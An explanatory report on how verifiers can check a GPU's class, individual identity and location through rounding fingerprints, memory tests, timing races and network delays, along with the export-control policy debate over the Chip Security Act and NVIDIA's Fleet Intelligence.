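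*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports tests of two versions of the RTX PRO 6000, a Max-Q workstation card and a server card, each with 188 SMs and 95 GiB of memory. The typical rounding error of their 16-bit matrix products was the same to three digits, but their speeds differed. In 16-bit tests, the Max-Q card, limited to 300 watts, reached 242 trillion operations per second, and the server card reached 404 trillion. A verifier that required 300 trillion would therefore catch a Max-Q card posing as a server card, but no minimum speed would stop a server card from passing as a Max-Q.

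A reseller rarely gains by supplying a faster GPU than the customer paid for, except when an older data-centre GPU rents for more than a newer consumer card with faster arithmetic. Imitation of a slower GPU by a faster one is a more serious problem for an inspector, because an operator might want an advanced chip to look like an older one.

### Tests that speed alone does not pass

Some substitutes fail regardless of their speed. An RTX 5090, for example, has about 31 GiB of memory, so it would fail a 60 GB residency test.

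A verifier could also test for number formats that some GPUs lack. According to Clifford and colleagues, the A100's tensor cores support 4-bit integers, while the newer H100's do not. But every 4-bit integer is also a valid 8-bit integer, so an H100 could do the calculation with its 8-bit circuits and might be fast enough to finish in time. The test works only if the workaround takes more extra time than the faster GPU saves.

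Checking rounding under a time limit looks more promising. The H100's tensor cores keep 26 binary digits, one more than the A100's, according to earlier studies that Khattak and colleagues summarise. Suppose an operator claims that an H100 is an A100. The verifier could choose inputs for which the extra digit changes the answer, and set a time limit based on the speed of an A100's tensor cores. If the H100 used its own tensor cores, some answers would be wrong. If it imitated the A100's rounding in software, it would lose most of its speed advantage. To set a reliable limit, the verifier would need to know how fast an H100 can run the best such imitation.

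Memory layout is harder to check remotely. A read that crosses from one half of a B200 to the other takes only 15.5 nanoseconds longer, so a remote verifier cannot time a single read itself and has to rely on the GPU's own clock. In principle, the verifier could use its own clock to time a chain of ten million dependent reads, which would increase the difference to 155 milliseconds. However, a GPU with faster memory could still pause to imitate the longer delay.

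A verifier can combine several tests, but passing all of them is weak evidence if a single advantage is enough to do so. A B200 presented as an A100 would pass both a time limit and a residency test, because it is faster and has more memory than an A100. Low error rates on correctly labelled GPUs give little protection against this, because an operator can read the tests and choose a GPU that passes them. A safer approach would be to list the GPUs that an operator might plausibly substitute and make sure that each one fails at least one test.

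The verifier should also combine the tests into a single task. If it checks memory, rounding and speed separately, the operator could use a different machine for each test. A task that uses data from the GPU's memory, depends on exact rounding and has one time limit would require one machine to have all three traits.

### Noise in the answers

An operator could instead try to hide the GPU's class by adding noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways to do this but do not measure how well either would work. The operator could flip random bits in the model's scores, which would need little extra computation, or add noise to the inputs, which would disturb border images but might also make the model's ordinary answers worse.

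The harm from flipping a bit depends on its position. If a 32-bit score is 6.5, flipping the last bit changes it by less than a millionth, while flipping the first bit of the fraction changes it to 4.5. A provider would prefer to change only the last few bits, but those changes may be too small to hide the GPU's rounding errors. Near 6.5, the BF16 format can represent only multiples of 1/32, so two GPUs that round a BF16 result differently may disagree by that much. A change of that size in one score would shift the relative odds of two words by about 3%. Most users would not notice, but it could change which word the model picks when two scores are close.

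Noise may hide an A100's fingerprint but does not create an H100's, so the verifier should treat an unrecognised answer as a failed check. A classifier that always picks the nearest known GPU cannot do this and needs a "none of these" result. In a test that requires an exact hash, any noise that changes the result makes the answer wrong.

The verifier can also reduce the noise by repeating a request and averaging the answers. If the provider adds fresh random noise each time, averaging *n* answers divides the noise's typical size by √*n*, so 100 repeats reduce it to a tenth. Averaging would not work if the provider always added the same noise to the same request, and the verifier would then have to combine answers to many different requests. Some variation between repeated answers is normal on a busy service, so variation alone is not evidence of cheating.

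### What a hashed record proves

Timing tests often produce a file of measurements that someone checks later. Alpay and Alpay protect theirs with a certificate that contains hashes of the test program, its settings, a summary of the delays, and the raw data. Anyone can recompute the hashes without a GPU. If someone changes a delay after the certificate is complete, the hashes no longer match.

The hashes do not show where the numbers came from. An operator could invent all 8,448 delays for an H200, hash them, and get a certificate that passes this check. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the certificate proves the evidence is consistent but not that the firmware is honest.

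Alpay and Başaran also check the calculations behind a record. Their system links each published figure to its measurements by a chain of hashes, and tests matrix products with Freivalds' random vectors. They found that if the vector was public before the GPU answered, a dishonest producer could place errors where it would not reveal them, and a result wrong by half its size passed the check. Comparing several GPUs did not help if all returned the same wrong result. In one trial, four matching copies of a wrong result all passed.

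The solution is to calculate the vector from a hash of the claimed result. Any change to the result then changes the vector, so the producer cannot know the vector before settling on a result. With this fix, the check rejected all four copies.

Even a correct product does not identify the GPU that computed it. Alpay and Başaran could no longer use the RTX PRO 6000 server card that had produced a record, so they repeated the record's calculations on an H200. The H200 reproduced all 20 rounding-error levels, within a tolerance, and all eight findings about whether results were repeatable. This is useful for checking old work, but it also means that an H200 could have produced those parts of the record. Only the eight speed figures were specific to the original card, and a reader has to trust whoever measured them.

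The verifier therefore has to time the replies itself or get the measurements from a machine that the operator cannot alter. Alpay and Başaran say that their records assume an honest host, and that a system whose host may be compromised also needs a hardware root of trust, such as a signing key inside a protected part of the processor. A protected host could sign the time at which the GPU's answer arrived, but it could not verify delays that the GPU measured internally, because it would be copying those numbers from a device it cannot inspect.

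## How cloned identities and relayed answers would be detected

A class fingerprint cannot tell one genuine H100 from another. If an operator forwards the verifier's challenge to an H100 in a different building, or a second H100 answers under the first one's identity, the answer will have the right rounding errors and arrive at a plausible speed. Both answers correctly pass the check, because it tests only whether a GPU of the claimed class did the work.

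Some designs do not distinguish between GPUs of the same model. The one from Monfared and colleagues, for example, is meant to rule out only other models. That may be enough for a cloud customer, since someone who pays for an H100 and gets a different H100 has usually lost nothing. But an inspector checking whether a particular chip is still in a particular country needs to know which chip replied.

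In a middle case, a supplier owns one H100, rents out ten, and forwards every test to the real one. The verifier can catch this without identifying individual chips by testing all ten at once. If a test takes half a second of a whole GPU's time, one GPU needs five seconds to answer ten tests. A residency test with a 60 GB buffer is stricter, because an 80 GB card cannot hold two such buffers.

### Where individual differences come from

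Small manufacturing differences between GPUs of the same model affect how fast signals travel and whether a memory cell starts as 0 or 1 when the power comes on. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a measurement that depends on these differences, so nobody can deliberately manufacture a second chip that gives the same results.

One source is the start-up pattern of a chip's fast memory, or SRAM, which Clifford and colleagues considered as a key for locking models. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read these patterns from the NVIDIA GTX 295, an old graphics card with two GPUs. Their program copied the shared memory of each multiprocessor before anything else overwrote it.

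In a test of 17 devices, each multiprocessor had 130,880 readable bits. After a restart, about 5% of the bits (roughly 6,500) differed from the first reading. Between different devices, 40–60% differed (at least 52,000). Two unrelated random patterns would differ in about half their bits, so the devices' patterns were almost unrelated. A verifier could set its threshold at 20% differing bits and have a wide margin on both sides.

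The method stopped working when the researchers installed a newer NVIDIA driver, which cleared much of the memory before the method could read it. It also failed on a newer NVIDIA card, and it never worked on cards from ATI, which AMD had bought. Clearing the memory is good practice because it stops one program from reading another's leftover data, but it means a verifier would need the manufacturer's help to use SRAM patterns today.

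The pattern is also a fixed secret, so anyone with administrator access who reads it once can send the same bits from another machine, even though nobody can build a chip that produces it. Van Aubel and colleagues therefore favour a processor instruction that would use the pattern inside the chip without releasing it.

### Speed differences between execution units

Timing can also tell identical GPUs apart, and it works on newer hardware. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page can do this. The page asks the GPU to draw several points at once, most of which need almost no work and one of which needs a long calculation. The drawing is finished only when the slowest point is, so the total time depends on the speed of the execution unit (one of the GPU's parallel processing blocks) that got the long calculation. The page repeats this with different points and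 collects a list of times.

The researchers trained a classifier on such lists from ten identical desktop computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards. It identified the right computer 95.8% of the time when the GPU's own timer measured how long the drawing took, and 70% when the computer's clock did. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

They also checked that the signal came from the graphics hardware. On two computers with graphics built into the main processor, they swapped the hard drives, and the classifier still labelled each machine by its processor. When they put the drives back and swapped the processors, the labels moved with the processors.

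The results were much weaker outside the laboratory. Over seven months, the researchers collected measurements from 2,550 volunteers' devices. The method picked the right device 5.4% of the time when it had one earlier set of measurements per device to compare against, and 9.2% of the time when it had ten. This is far better than guessing, which would have succeeded 0.05% of the time, but a verifier could not rely on the method alone.

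An extended version of the study, *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026), gives some reasons for the drop. On ten identical Intel machines, accuracy reached 93% in the laboratory, but a classifier trained before a restart was right only 50.3% of the time afterwards. Some machines' fingerprints stayed the same, while others' changed a great deal. A browser update cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C made no difference.

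The extended version also tests the method as a defence against false claims. A website compares the drawing times with the average for the graphics hardware that the visitor's browser reports. With the threshold set to catch 99% of false claims, the site accepted only 19.4% of honest visitors. At 99.9%, it accepted 9%. These acceptance rates may be tolerable for a login page, where a rejected honest visitor only has to enter an extra code, but an inspector who wrongly rejected four out of five honest GPUs would learn very little.

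### Races on a shared counter

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) introduced AtomicIncrement, a technique that Tee and Happel later adapted. Threads compete to increment a shared counter, and each records the value it finds, which shows the order in which they reached the counter rather than how long they took. A classifier identified the right device out of 500 with 70% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for guessing. In a further analysis of more than two million fingerprints, accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. If the 500 devices included different GPU models, some of the 70% accuracy would come from differences between models, which are easier to detect.

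Laor and colleagues built a similar race and tested it on their ten identical Intel machines. It was right 98% of the time and took 150 milliseconds, compared with about eight seconds for one of their drawing tests.

Tee and Happel identify a chip by its fingerprint because they worry that an operator with physical access could extract its secret key with laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip at microscopic scale. Their test works as follows:

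1. The GPU runs a warm-up so that measurements start from a similar state.
2. The verifier's seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, which picks one thread on each SM and a short delay for it.
3. Each chosen thread waits for its delay, adds one to the counter and records its place.
4. The GPU repeats this for many rounds with new threads and delays, and from time to time brings all the SMs back into step.
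5. The program joins the records from all the SMs into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

Using one thread per SM reduces noise, and changing the thread and delay in every round makes differences between chips more likely to appear. Tee and Happel arrived at this design by trial and error because NVIDIA does not publish enough about its chips to derive it from theory. The exact physical cause of the differences is therefore unknown.

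The researchers ran 16 seeds on eight GPUs, and different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. A 32-bit seed would have about 4.3 billion possible values, so at 2.9 seconds per run, an operator would need almost 400 years to record the answers to all of them on one GPU. That protection disappears if the verifier's list of enrolled seeds leaks, since the operator would then have to record answers only for those seeds.

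### The trial on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel ran the trial's 480 runs on GPUs rented through the marketplace vast.ai. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight of the ten runs as enrolment and the other two as later checks, then combined the results over the possible ways of choosing those two.

They use L1 distance to measure how far apart two fingerprints are. Suppose GPU A's enrolled fingerprint is (4, 9, 2), GPU B's is (7, 5, 3), and a new reading is (5, 8, 2). The distance to A is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the distance to B is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so they assign the reading to A. Real fingerprints are far longer, but the comparison is the same and needs no trained classifier.

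| Runs per check | Right GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Two, using the closer match | 100% | 98.5–100% |

The second run helps because a GPU occasionally produces an unusually noisy fingerprint but rarely does so twice in a row. The perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%. Taking the better of two runs also gives a substitute GPU two chances to pass. If its chance of passing were 1% on each run, and the runs were independent, it would pass at least one about 2% of the time.

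Enrolment also takes time, about 23 seconds for eight runs of one seed. A verifier who wanted a new seed every day for five years would need about 1,800 seeds, or 12 hours of testing per GPU before sale. That seems acceptable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but enrolling enough seeds for hourly checks over the same period would take 12 days per GPU.

Tee and Happel call their work a proof of concept and list what they have not tested:

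- **Scale.** With more GPUs, some will have similar fingerprints by chance. The researchers expect to need more runs per GPU at both enrolment and checking.
- **Ageing and handling.** A GPU may run for years, and its owner will ship it and switch it off and on. Nobody knows whether the fingerprint survives this. The restart results from Laor and colleagues are a reason for caution, although their test measured something different.
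- **Temperature.** The verifier may have to enrol each GPU at several temperatures or correct for the difference.
- **Simulation.** The method fails if an operator can predict a GPU's answers without the GPU.

Software emulation may be the hardest of these to settle. *PUFs* (2012), a conference presentation on tests of 96 purpose-built chips, notes that software can emulate some PUFs given a large number of challenges and answers. An operator who owns the GPU can produce nearly 30,000 examples a day by running the public test with seeds it chooses. Tee and Happel suggest using several different tests and keeping some of them secret until they are needed. The verifier would have to enrol the secret tests before handing over the GPU.

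### Finding a copied key

The key behind a manufacturer's signed identity is hard to extract, but any device with a copy of the key can produce valid signatures.

The most obvious sign of a copy is one identity in two places. Suppose a GPU answers a check in Frankfurt, and ten minutes later a GPU with the same identity number answers one in Singapore, about 10,000 km away. Nobody could have moved the chip that fast, but a single chip might have answered both checks if the operator relayed one of them. Response times can distinguish a relay from a copy. A signal in fibre needs about 100 milliseconds to travel between the two cities and back, so if servers in both cities get their replies within a few milliseconds, at least two devices have the key.

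This works only if the verifiers in Frankfurt and Singapore compare records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chips and their owners, run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The registry would have to allow for ordinary repairs. In a fleet of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs that the paper cites, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 GPUs would have about 45 legitimate replacements a year.

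A registry will not notice a copy if the operator moves the real chip to a site that nobody checks and leaves a decoy with the copied key in its place. A physical fingerprint adds a second test that the copied key does not help with:

| Key | Physical fingerprint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Matches | The enrolled chip answered, either directly or through a relay |
| Valid | Does not match | Another device has a copy of the key, or the chip's fingerprint has changed |
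| Invalid or revoked | Matches | The enrolled chip answered, but its firmware or certificate has a problem |
| Invalid or revoked | Does not match | A different chip answered |

The second row is ambiguous until someone measures how much fingerprints drift over a GPU's life. A verifier could repeat the test with other seeds, which should remove random noise but not the effects of ageing.

Once a verifier is confident that someone has copied a key, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate. Every device that uses the key then fails verification, including the genuine one. This may be unfair to the genuine device's owner, for example if a previous owner extracted the key. NVIDIA's identity key is permanent, so the owner could not install a new one. Revocation also has no effect on copies that nobody has noticed or on verifiers that do not check for it.

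Before revoking a key, an inspector could ask to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest randomly requesting chips for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the specified chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would look for swapped serial numbers and replicas.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing servers during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald would check serial numbers first, then confirm them with a signed report from the powered-on chip. The report would expose a non-working replica, but a working GPU with a copied key would pass, so the strictest inspection would also run a physical fingerprint test.

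### How delay limits distance

A physical fingerprint can show that the right chip answered, but the answer may have travelled a long way. Distance bounding deals with this by measuring how long the reply takes. If *ρ* is the round-trip time, the chip can be no farther away than

*r* = ½ × *ρ* × *κ* × *c*

where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum and *κ* is about ⅔ for optical fibre. The half is there because the signal travels both ways, so each millisecond of round trip allows about 100 km.

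The calculation assumes that the GPU replies at once, but a fingerprint test takes time, which the verifier has to subtract before calculating the distance. Each millisecond of uncertainty about the test's duration adds 100 km of uncertainty about the distance. Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds, but they have not published how much that varies, so the percentages below are only illustrations.

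| Test | Uncertainty in the test's duration | Extra distance it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds | 1%, or 1.5 ms | 150 km |
| 2.9 seconds | 0.1%, or 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 2.9 seconds | 1%, or 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 2.9 seconds | 7%, or 203 ms | 20,300 km |

With 1% variation, an operator could move a GPU from Singapore to southern China and the answer might still arrive on time. With 7% variation, the GPU could be anywhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

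Tee and Happel point out a problem besides random variation. An operator might overclock the GPU (run it above its normal speed) or find a faster way to perform the test, then use the time saved to relay messages over a longer distance. The verifier therefore needs to know the shortest time in which anyone could complete the test, not just the average time on an ordinary GPU.

A shorter test would make relaying harder to hide. With the 150-millisecond race that Laor and colleagues tried, a 1% variation in run time would hide a relay only if it were within 150 km. However, nobody has shown that such a short race can tell H200s apart.

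To rule out relayed answers, the verifier has to receive the fingerprint itself within a tight time limit. If only the signed reply has to be fast, a decoy with a copied key could send it from the expected building while the real chip answered the fingerprint test from 2,000 km away, and both answers would look correct.

### Locating a GPU over the internet

Verifiers measure delays from several landmarks, which are servers or probes at known locations. Each delay puts the GPU inside a circle around one landmark, and the GPU must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route and that congestion slows it further. This makes the circles larger than they need to be, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025)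 rates the approach as "relatively low precision".

Alpay and Alpay tried it on rented GPUs with very different results.

| GPU or advertised site | Landmarks that gave a result | Tightest limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine distant cities but not Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Placed within 270 km of the declared site; ruled out all 11 decoys |
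| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Placed within 44 km of the claimed data centre; ruled out all 11 decoys |

For the Sofia server, the researchers measured the delay from the rented machine out to the landmarks. They needed other evidence to rule out Iceland, such as the fact that a Bulgarian company owned the network address. For the B200, they reversed the direction and had volunteers' probes in the RIPE Atlas network contact the machine. This suits a suspicious verifier better because the operator does not control the clocks that time the delay. One probe reported a delay that was impossibly short for its registered position, so the researchers discarded it and used the other 168. The nearest of these had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km limit.

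Those limits assume ordinary fibre. A radio link carries signals at almost the speed of light, which would raise the limit from 100 to 150 km per millisecond and the B200's from 79 to about 120 km. A faster link makes only a small difference to a verifier who uses such physical limits, but it matters more to one who judges distance by typical internet delays. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator with private fibre or other fast connections could beat those delays and make a chip seem closer than it is.

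An operator can always add delay, so a slow reply doesn't show where the GPU is. The verifier should require a fast reply to a landmark inside the permitted area and fail the check if none arrives. This means having a landmark close to every permitted data centre. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a suitable network, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. They also report that NVIDIA is building such a system with its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

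The landmarks must also be trustworthy, because an attacker who controls one can report any delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a protocol that still works when a certain share of the landmarks are compromised. Similarly, Alpay and Alpay could ignore one bad probe because 168 others agreed.

### Whether the located machine contains the GPU

The landmarks used to locate the B200 contacted an open network port on the server, and the server's ordinary software replied without involving the GPU. The result shows only where the server was. The network delays would have been the same if the server had forwarded the GPU test to another site.

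Alpay and Alpay argue that their map of memory delays closes this gap, because a GPU at the relay site would have a different map from the enrolled one. This is a reasonable answer to a relay in which a GPU at the permitted site answers for an enrolled GPU that has moved. It does not cover a relay in which the operator moves the enrolled GPU and leaves a plain server behind. The server can answer the landmarks itself and forward the memory test to the enrolled GPU, which would produce the correct map. The researchers did not test either kind of relay.

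Alpay and Alpay's identity test is also weaker than this argument requires. It compared two different products, so it does not show that the map could tell two RTX 5090s apart. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that it could. In the later study by Alpay and Başaran, two L40s had clearly different maps, but two cards are too few to estimate how often a substitute would pass.

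To bind a location to a GPU, a nearby landmark would have to send a fresh challenge that only the enrolled chip can answer, and set a time limit on that same answer. Tee and Happel's seeded race uses a fresh challenge, and Alpay and Alpay's measurements use nearby landmarks. Nobody has yet published a test that combines the two and is short enough to confine a GPU to one country.

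## When knowing the class of GPU is enough

A verifier doesn't always need to know which chip replied or where it is. The main uses of GPU checks differ in what the verifier must find out and who is harmed by a wrong answer.

| Use | What the verifier needs to know | If a wrong GPU passes | If a right GPU fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a GPU or using a model service | Whether the hardware is as good as the hardware on the bill | The customer overpays | An honest seller loses income or reputation |
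| Keeping a model on approved hardware | Whether this user may run the model | A thief can use the model | A paying user cannot load it |
| Export controls and agreements on AI computing | Whether each declared chip is where it should be, and whether there are undeclared ones | Smuggling continues | An innocent operator faces an investigation |

### Customers and refunds

A customer who gets a slower GPU than they paid for mostly loses money. Suppose a job would take 1,000 hours on an H100 that rents for $3 an hour. If the seller secretly supplies a GPU half as fast, the job takes 2,000 hours and costs $6,000 instead of $3,000. A customer who suspects this can move to another provider, and a cheap test with a moderate error rate is good enough for that decision.

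A refund requires stronger evidence, because the seller can offer innocent explanations. Other work on the server could explain a slow result, and a new version of PyTorch could explain a changed arithmetic fingerprint. The seller would have more trouble explaining why a GPU sold with 80 GB of memory cannot hold 60 GB of test data when the customer has rented the whole card and nothing else is running.

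The simplest solution is a contract that requires signed attestation with a nonce chosen by the customer. If the seller cannot provide it, the customer doesn't have to argue about statistics. For GPUs without a signed identity, a customer could build a case in three steps:

1. Save the test program, the raw results, and the driver and library versions.
2. Run the same program with the same versions on a GPU known to be of the promised class, and on one of the suspected class.
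3. Ask the marketplace or another third party to repeat the test on the seller's machine, since the seller could accuse the customer of inventing the results.

A fingerprint that matches the suspected class and not the promised one would be much more persuasive than a mismatch alone. The evidence would still cover only the time of the test, so a customer who suspects that the seller moves jobs afterwards would need results from the job itself.

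A faster substitute often does no harm. Someone who pays for an H100 and gets an H200 has more memory and will probably finish sooner. But the substitution matters to a customer who needs bit-identical results, because the substitute may round differently. It also matters if the substitute lacks a required feature. An RTX 5090, for example, may be fast enough for a job, but it is not on NVIDIA's list of GPUs for confidential containers. A contract could avoid some disputes by specifying memory, speed and security features as well as the product name.

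Customers of a model service pay for answers, so the model matters more to them than the GPU. In the comparison of an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, switching GPUs often changed the text but changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. A provider could do more harm by running a degraded model on the promised GPU, and checking the GPU's class would not reveal this. A complaint about poor answers should therefore rest on evidence about the model, such as a trusted recomputation of some disputed requests.

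### Model owners and access

A GPU's class is only a rough guide to whether a user has permission to run a model. Clifford and colleagues suggest locking a medical model to approved, calibrated equipment, such as one particular MRI scanner. They also suggest that carmakers could distribute new driving models more freely if the models ran only in authorised vehicles. A class fingerprint could keep such models off unsuitable hardware, but they would still run on every scanner or vehicle with the same processor, including those of people who never paid for the model.

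Soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, can cover an even broader class because they depend on features that several products may share. Clifford and colleagues surveyed ten AI chips and chip families and found that only NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's AIE supported 4-bit integers. A lock based on that format would favour these two very different products over the newer H100.

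A lock based on a class fingerprint can stop casual copying, but a determined thief can rent a GPU of the right class and read the fingerprint from it. This requires little more than the price of a short rental and the work of understanding the method. An owner who wants to approve individual users needs a secret that differs between machines. Clifford and colleagues describe an earlier scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network, which trains a model to work only with a secret key stored in a trusted device.

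Locks can also exclude people the owner didn't mean to keep out. Clifford and colleagues warn that tying models to particular hardware could create barriers for people and organisations with limited resources. A university with older GPUs might be unable to run a model that a well-funded thief could unlock by renting the right GPU for a day. But they also think locks could improve access. Some companies offer their models only through an online service because they fear theft, and a lock might persuade them to let customers run the models offline.

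### Smuggled chips are genuine chips

Export controls restrict who may receive a chip, but a class check would pass a smuggled chip every time. An H100 shipped illegally to China has the same rounding errors, memory layout and speed as one in a licensed data centre, and it also has a valid signed identity.

Class checks could still help an inspector confirm a declared inventory. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 H200s but has sold 100 of them. The inspector could send a separate 100 GB residency test to all 1,000 at once. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so it can hold the data for only one test, and the remaining 900 GPUs could not answer all 1,000 tests in time. To pass, the operator would need other GPUs with enough memory to be available for every surprise check. Monfared and colleagues have tried the residency test only on an H100, so an inspector would first have to show that it works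 on a large group of H200s.

This kind of check can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. If the operator keeps another 500 GPUs in an undeclared building, no challenge will reach them. The check also doesn't show who uses the GPUs, which matters when a foreign customer rents restricted chips over the internet instead of importing them.

A second use is to rule out hardware more powerful than the rules allow. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows exports of the older H200 to China case by case. An inspector at a site with licensed H200s might therefore want to check whether any are really B200s.

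A test could easily separate the two products if the operator were honest, but a dishonest operator can slow a B200 down to match an H200. A remote check would therefore need a task that a disguised B200 fails despite its speed. Otherwise the inspector would have to visit the site and run the test on a trusted host, or examine the hardware directly.

### What governance researchers ask for

Most proposals for tracking chips therefore start with identity and location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a method for locating a chip from the timing of its replies. The method requires proof that the intended GPU replied, which a class fingerprint cannot provide.

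Tee and Happel also want a fingerprint that needs no changes to manufacturing and no extra measuring device, so that governments could use it on existing chips. They say inside knowledge from GPU makers would greatly help designers test it against attacks.

Agreements between governments raise broader questions, such as what an operator trains and how much computing it uses. Scher and Thiergart, who examined ways to verify such agreements in 2025, consider network delay a relatively imprecise way to locate chips. It may be precise enough to show which continent a chip is on, but not which side of a border. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. A class check that a skilled operator could defeat might still be useful in a layered system if the other layers do not share its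 weakness.

Monfared and colleagues want to measure how heavily an operator uses a GPU after delivery, without exposing a customer's data or model design. They offer their timing and memory tests as a complement to attestation, since a signature can identify a chip without showing how busy it is.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US Congress is close to making some form of chip verification compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and that China's government had denounced the measures.

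Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, but the House's bill includes it and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

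The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require such a mechanism for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible at enactment.

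Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options under the March draft: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and location "pings" from the chips. Attestation here appears to mean a company's own statement, not a signature from a GPU. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, and any one could be enough, so the draft requires neither cryptographic keys nor fingerprints.

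Fingerprints seem to fit the definition as a software mechanism, but a class fingerprint could not show that someone had diverted a chip. An individual fingerprint could help show this, though a method tested on 24 H200s may not count as feasible for large numbers of exported chips. Signed identities have a clear advantage here because NVIDIA already offers them on many of its newer data-centre GPUs.

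### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional software service, which it described as a way for data-centre operators to monitor power use, temperature and faults. The software could also indicate which country a GPU was in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

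On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers verify their products' identity and location for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery. The requirement is likely to matter most in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) links to new US rules on remote access to GPU servers.

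Fleet Intelligence identifies GPUs by keys rather than fingerprints. An agent, a small program on the host, sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA explains that the service checks a GPU's integrity using the company's Remote Attestation Service and the manifests of expected firmware measurements. On its page about a related service, GPU Health, NVIDIA says that the agent signs its evidence with certificates on the device. The system estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). None of these descriptions mentions rounding errors, memory layout or manufacturing differences.

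The system shows only hosts on which the operator has installed the agent, according to NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide*, so a smuggler could leave the agent off an undeclared server. Attestation is also limited to the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the software can monitor Hopper GPUs, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. For an H100 or H200, the service may therefore have to rely on the identity that software on the host reports.

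Measured fingerprints could help with the second gap. A class test could catch an old or inferior card that reports itself as an H200, while an individual fingerprint might distinguish the original H200 from a replacement. Neither would help with the first gap, because a fingerprint program also has to run on the machine.

### Software now, or hardware and inspections

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that governments can start with tools that already exist. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that the company could implement the tracking measures, but NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

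Supporters of early deployment emphasize speed. Software can reach chips already installed, whereas a new hardware design protects only later chips. Even an imperfect check makes smugglers do more work, such as keeping a decoy running or falsifying a server's reports. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants the Commerce Department to act well before the Act's deadlines, which are longer than in its original version.

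The opposing argument is that software cannot solve a problem of physical control. The operator owns the host, can study the chip for years, and may have the equipment to extract its key. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use. On this view, an easily deployed check may be worse than none if officials trust a passing result and stop looking. A reliable system would need hardware that resists tampering or shows evidence of it, or inspectors who can see the chips in person.

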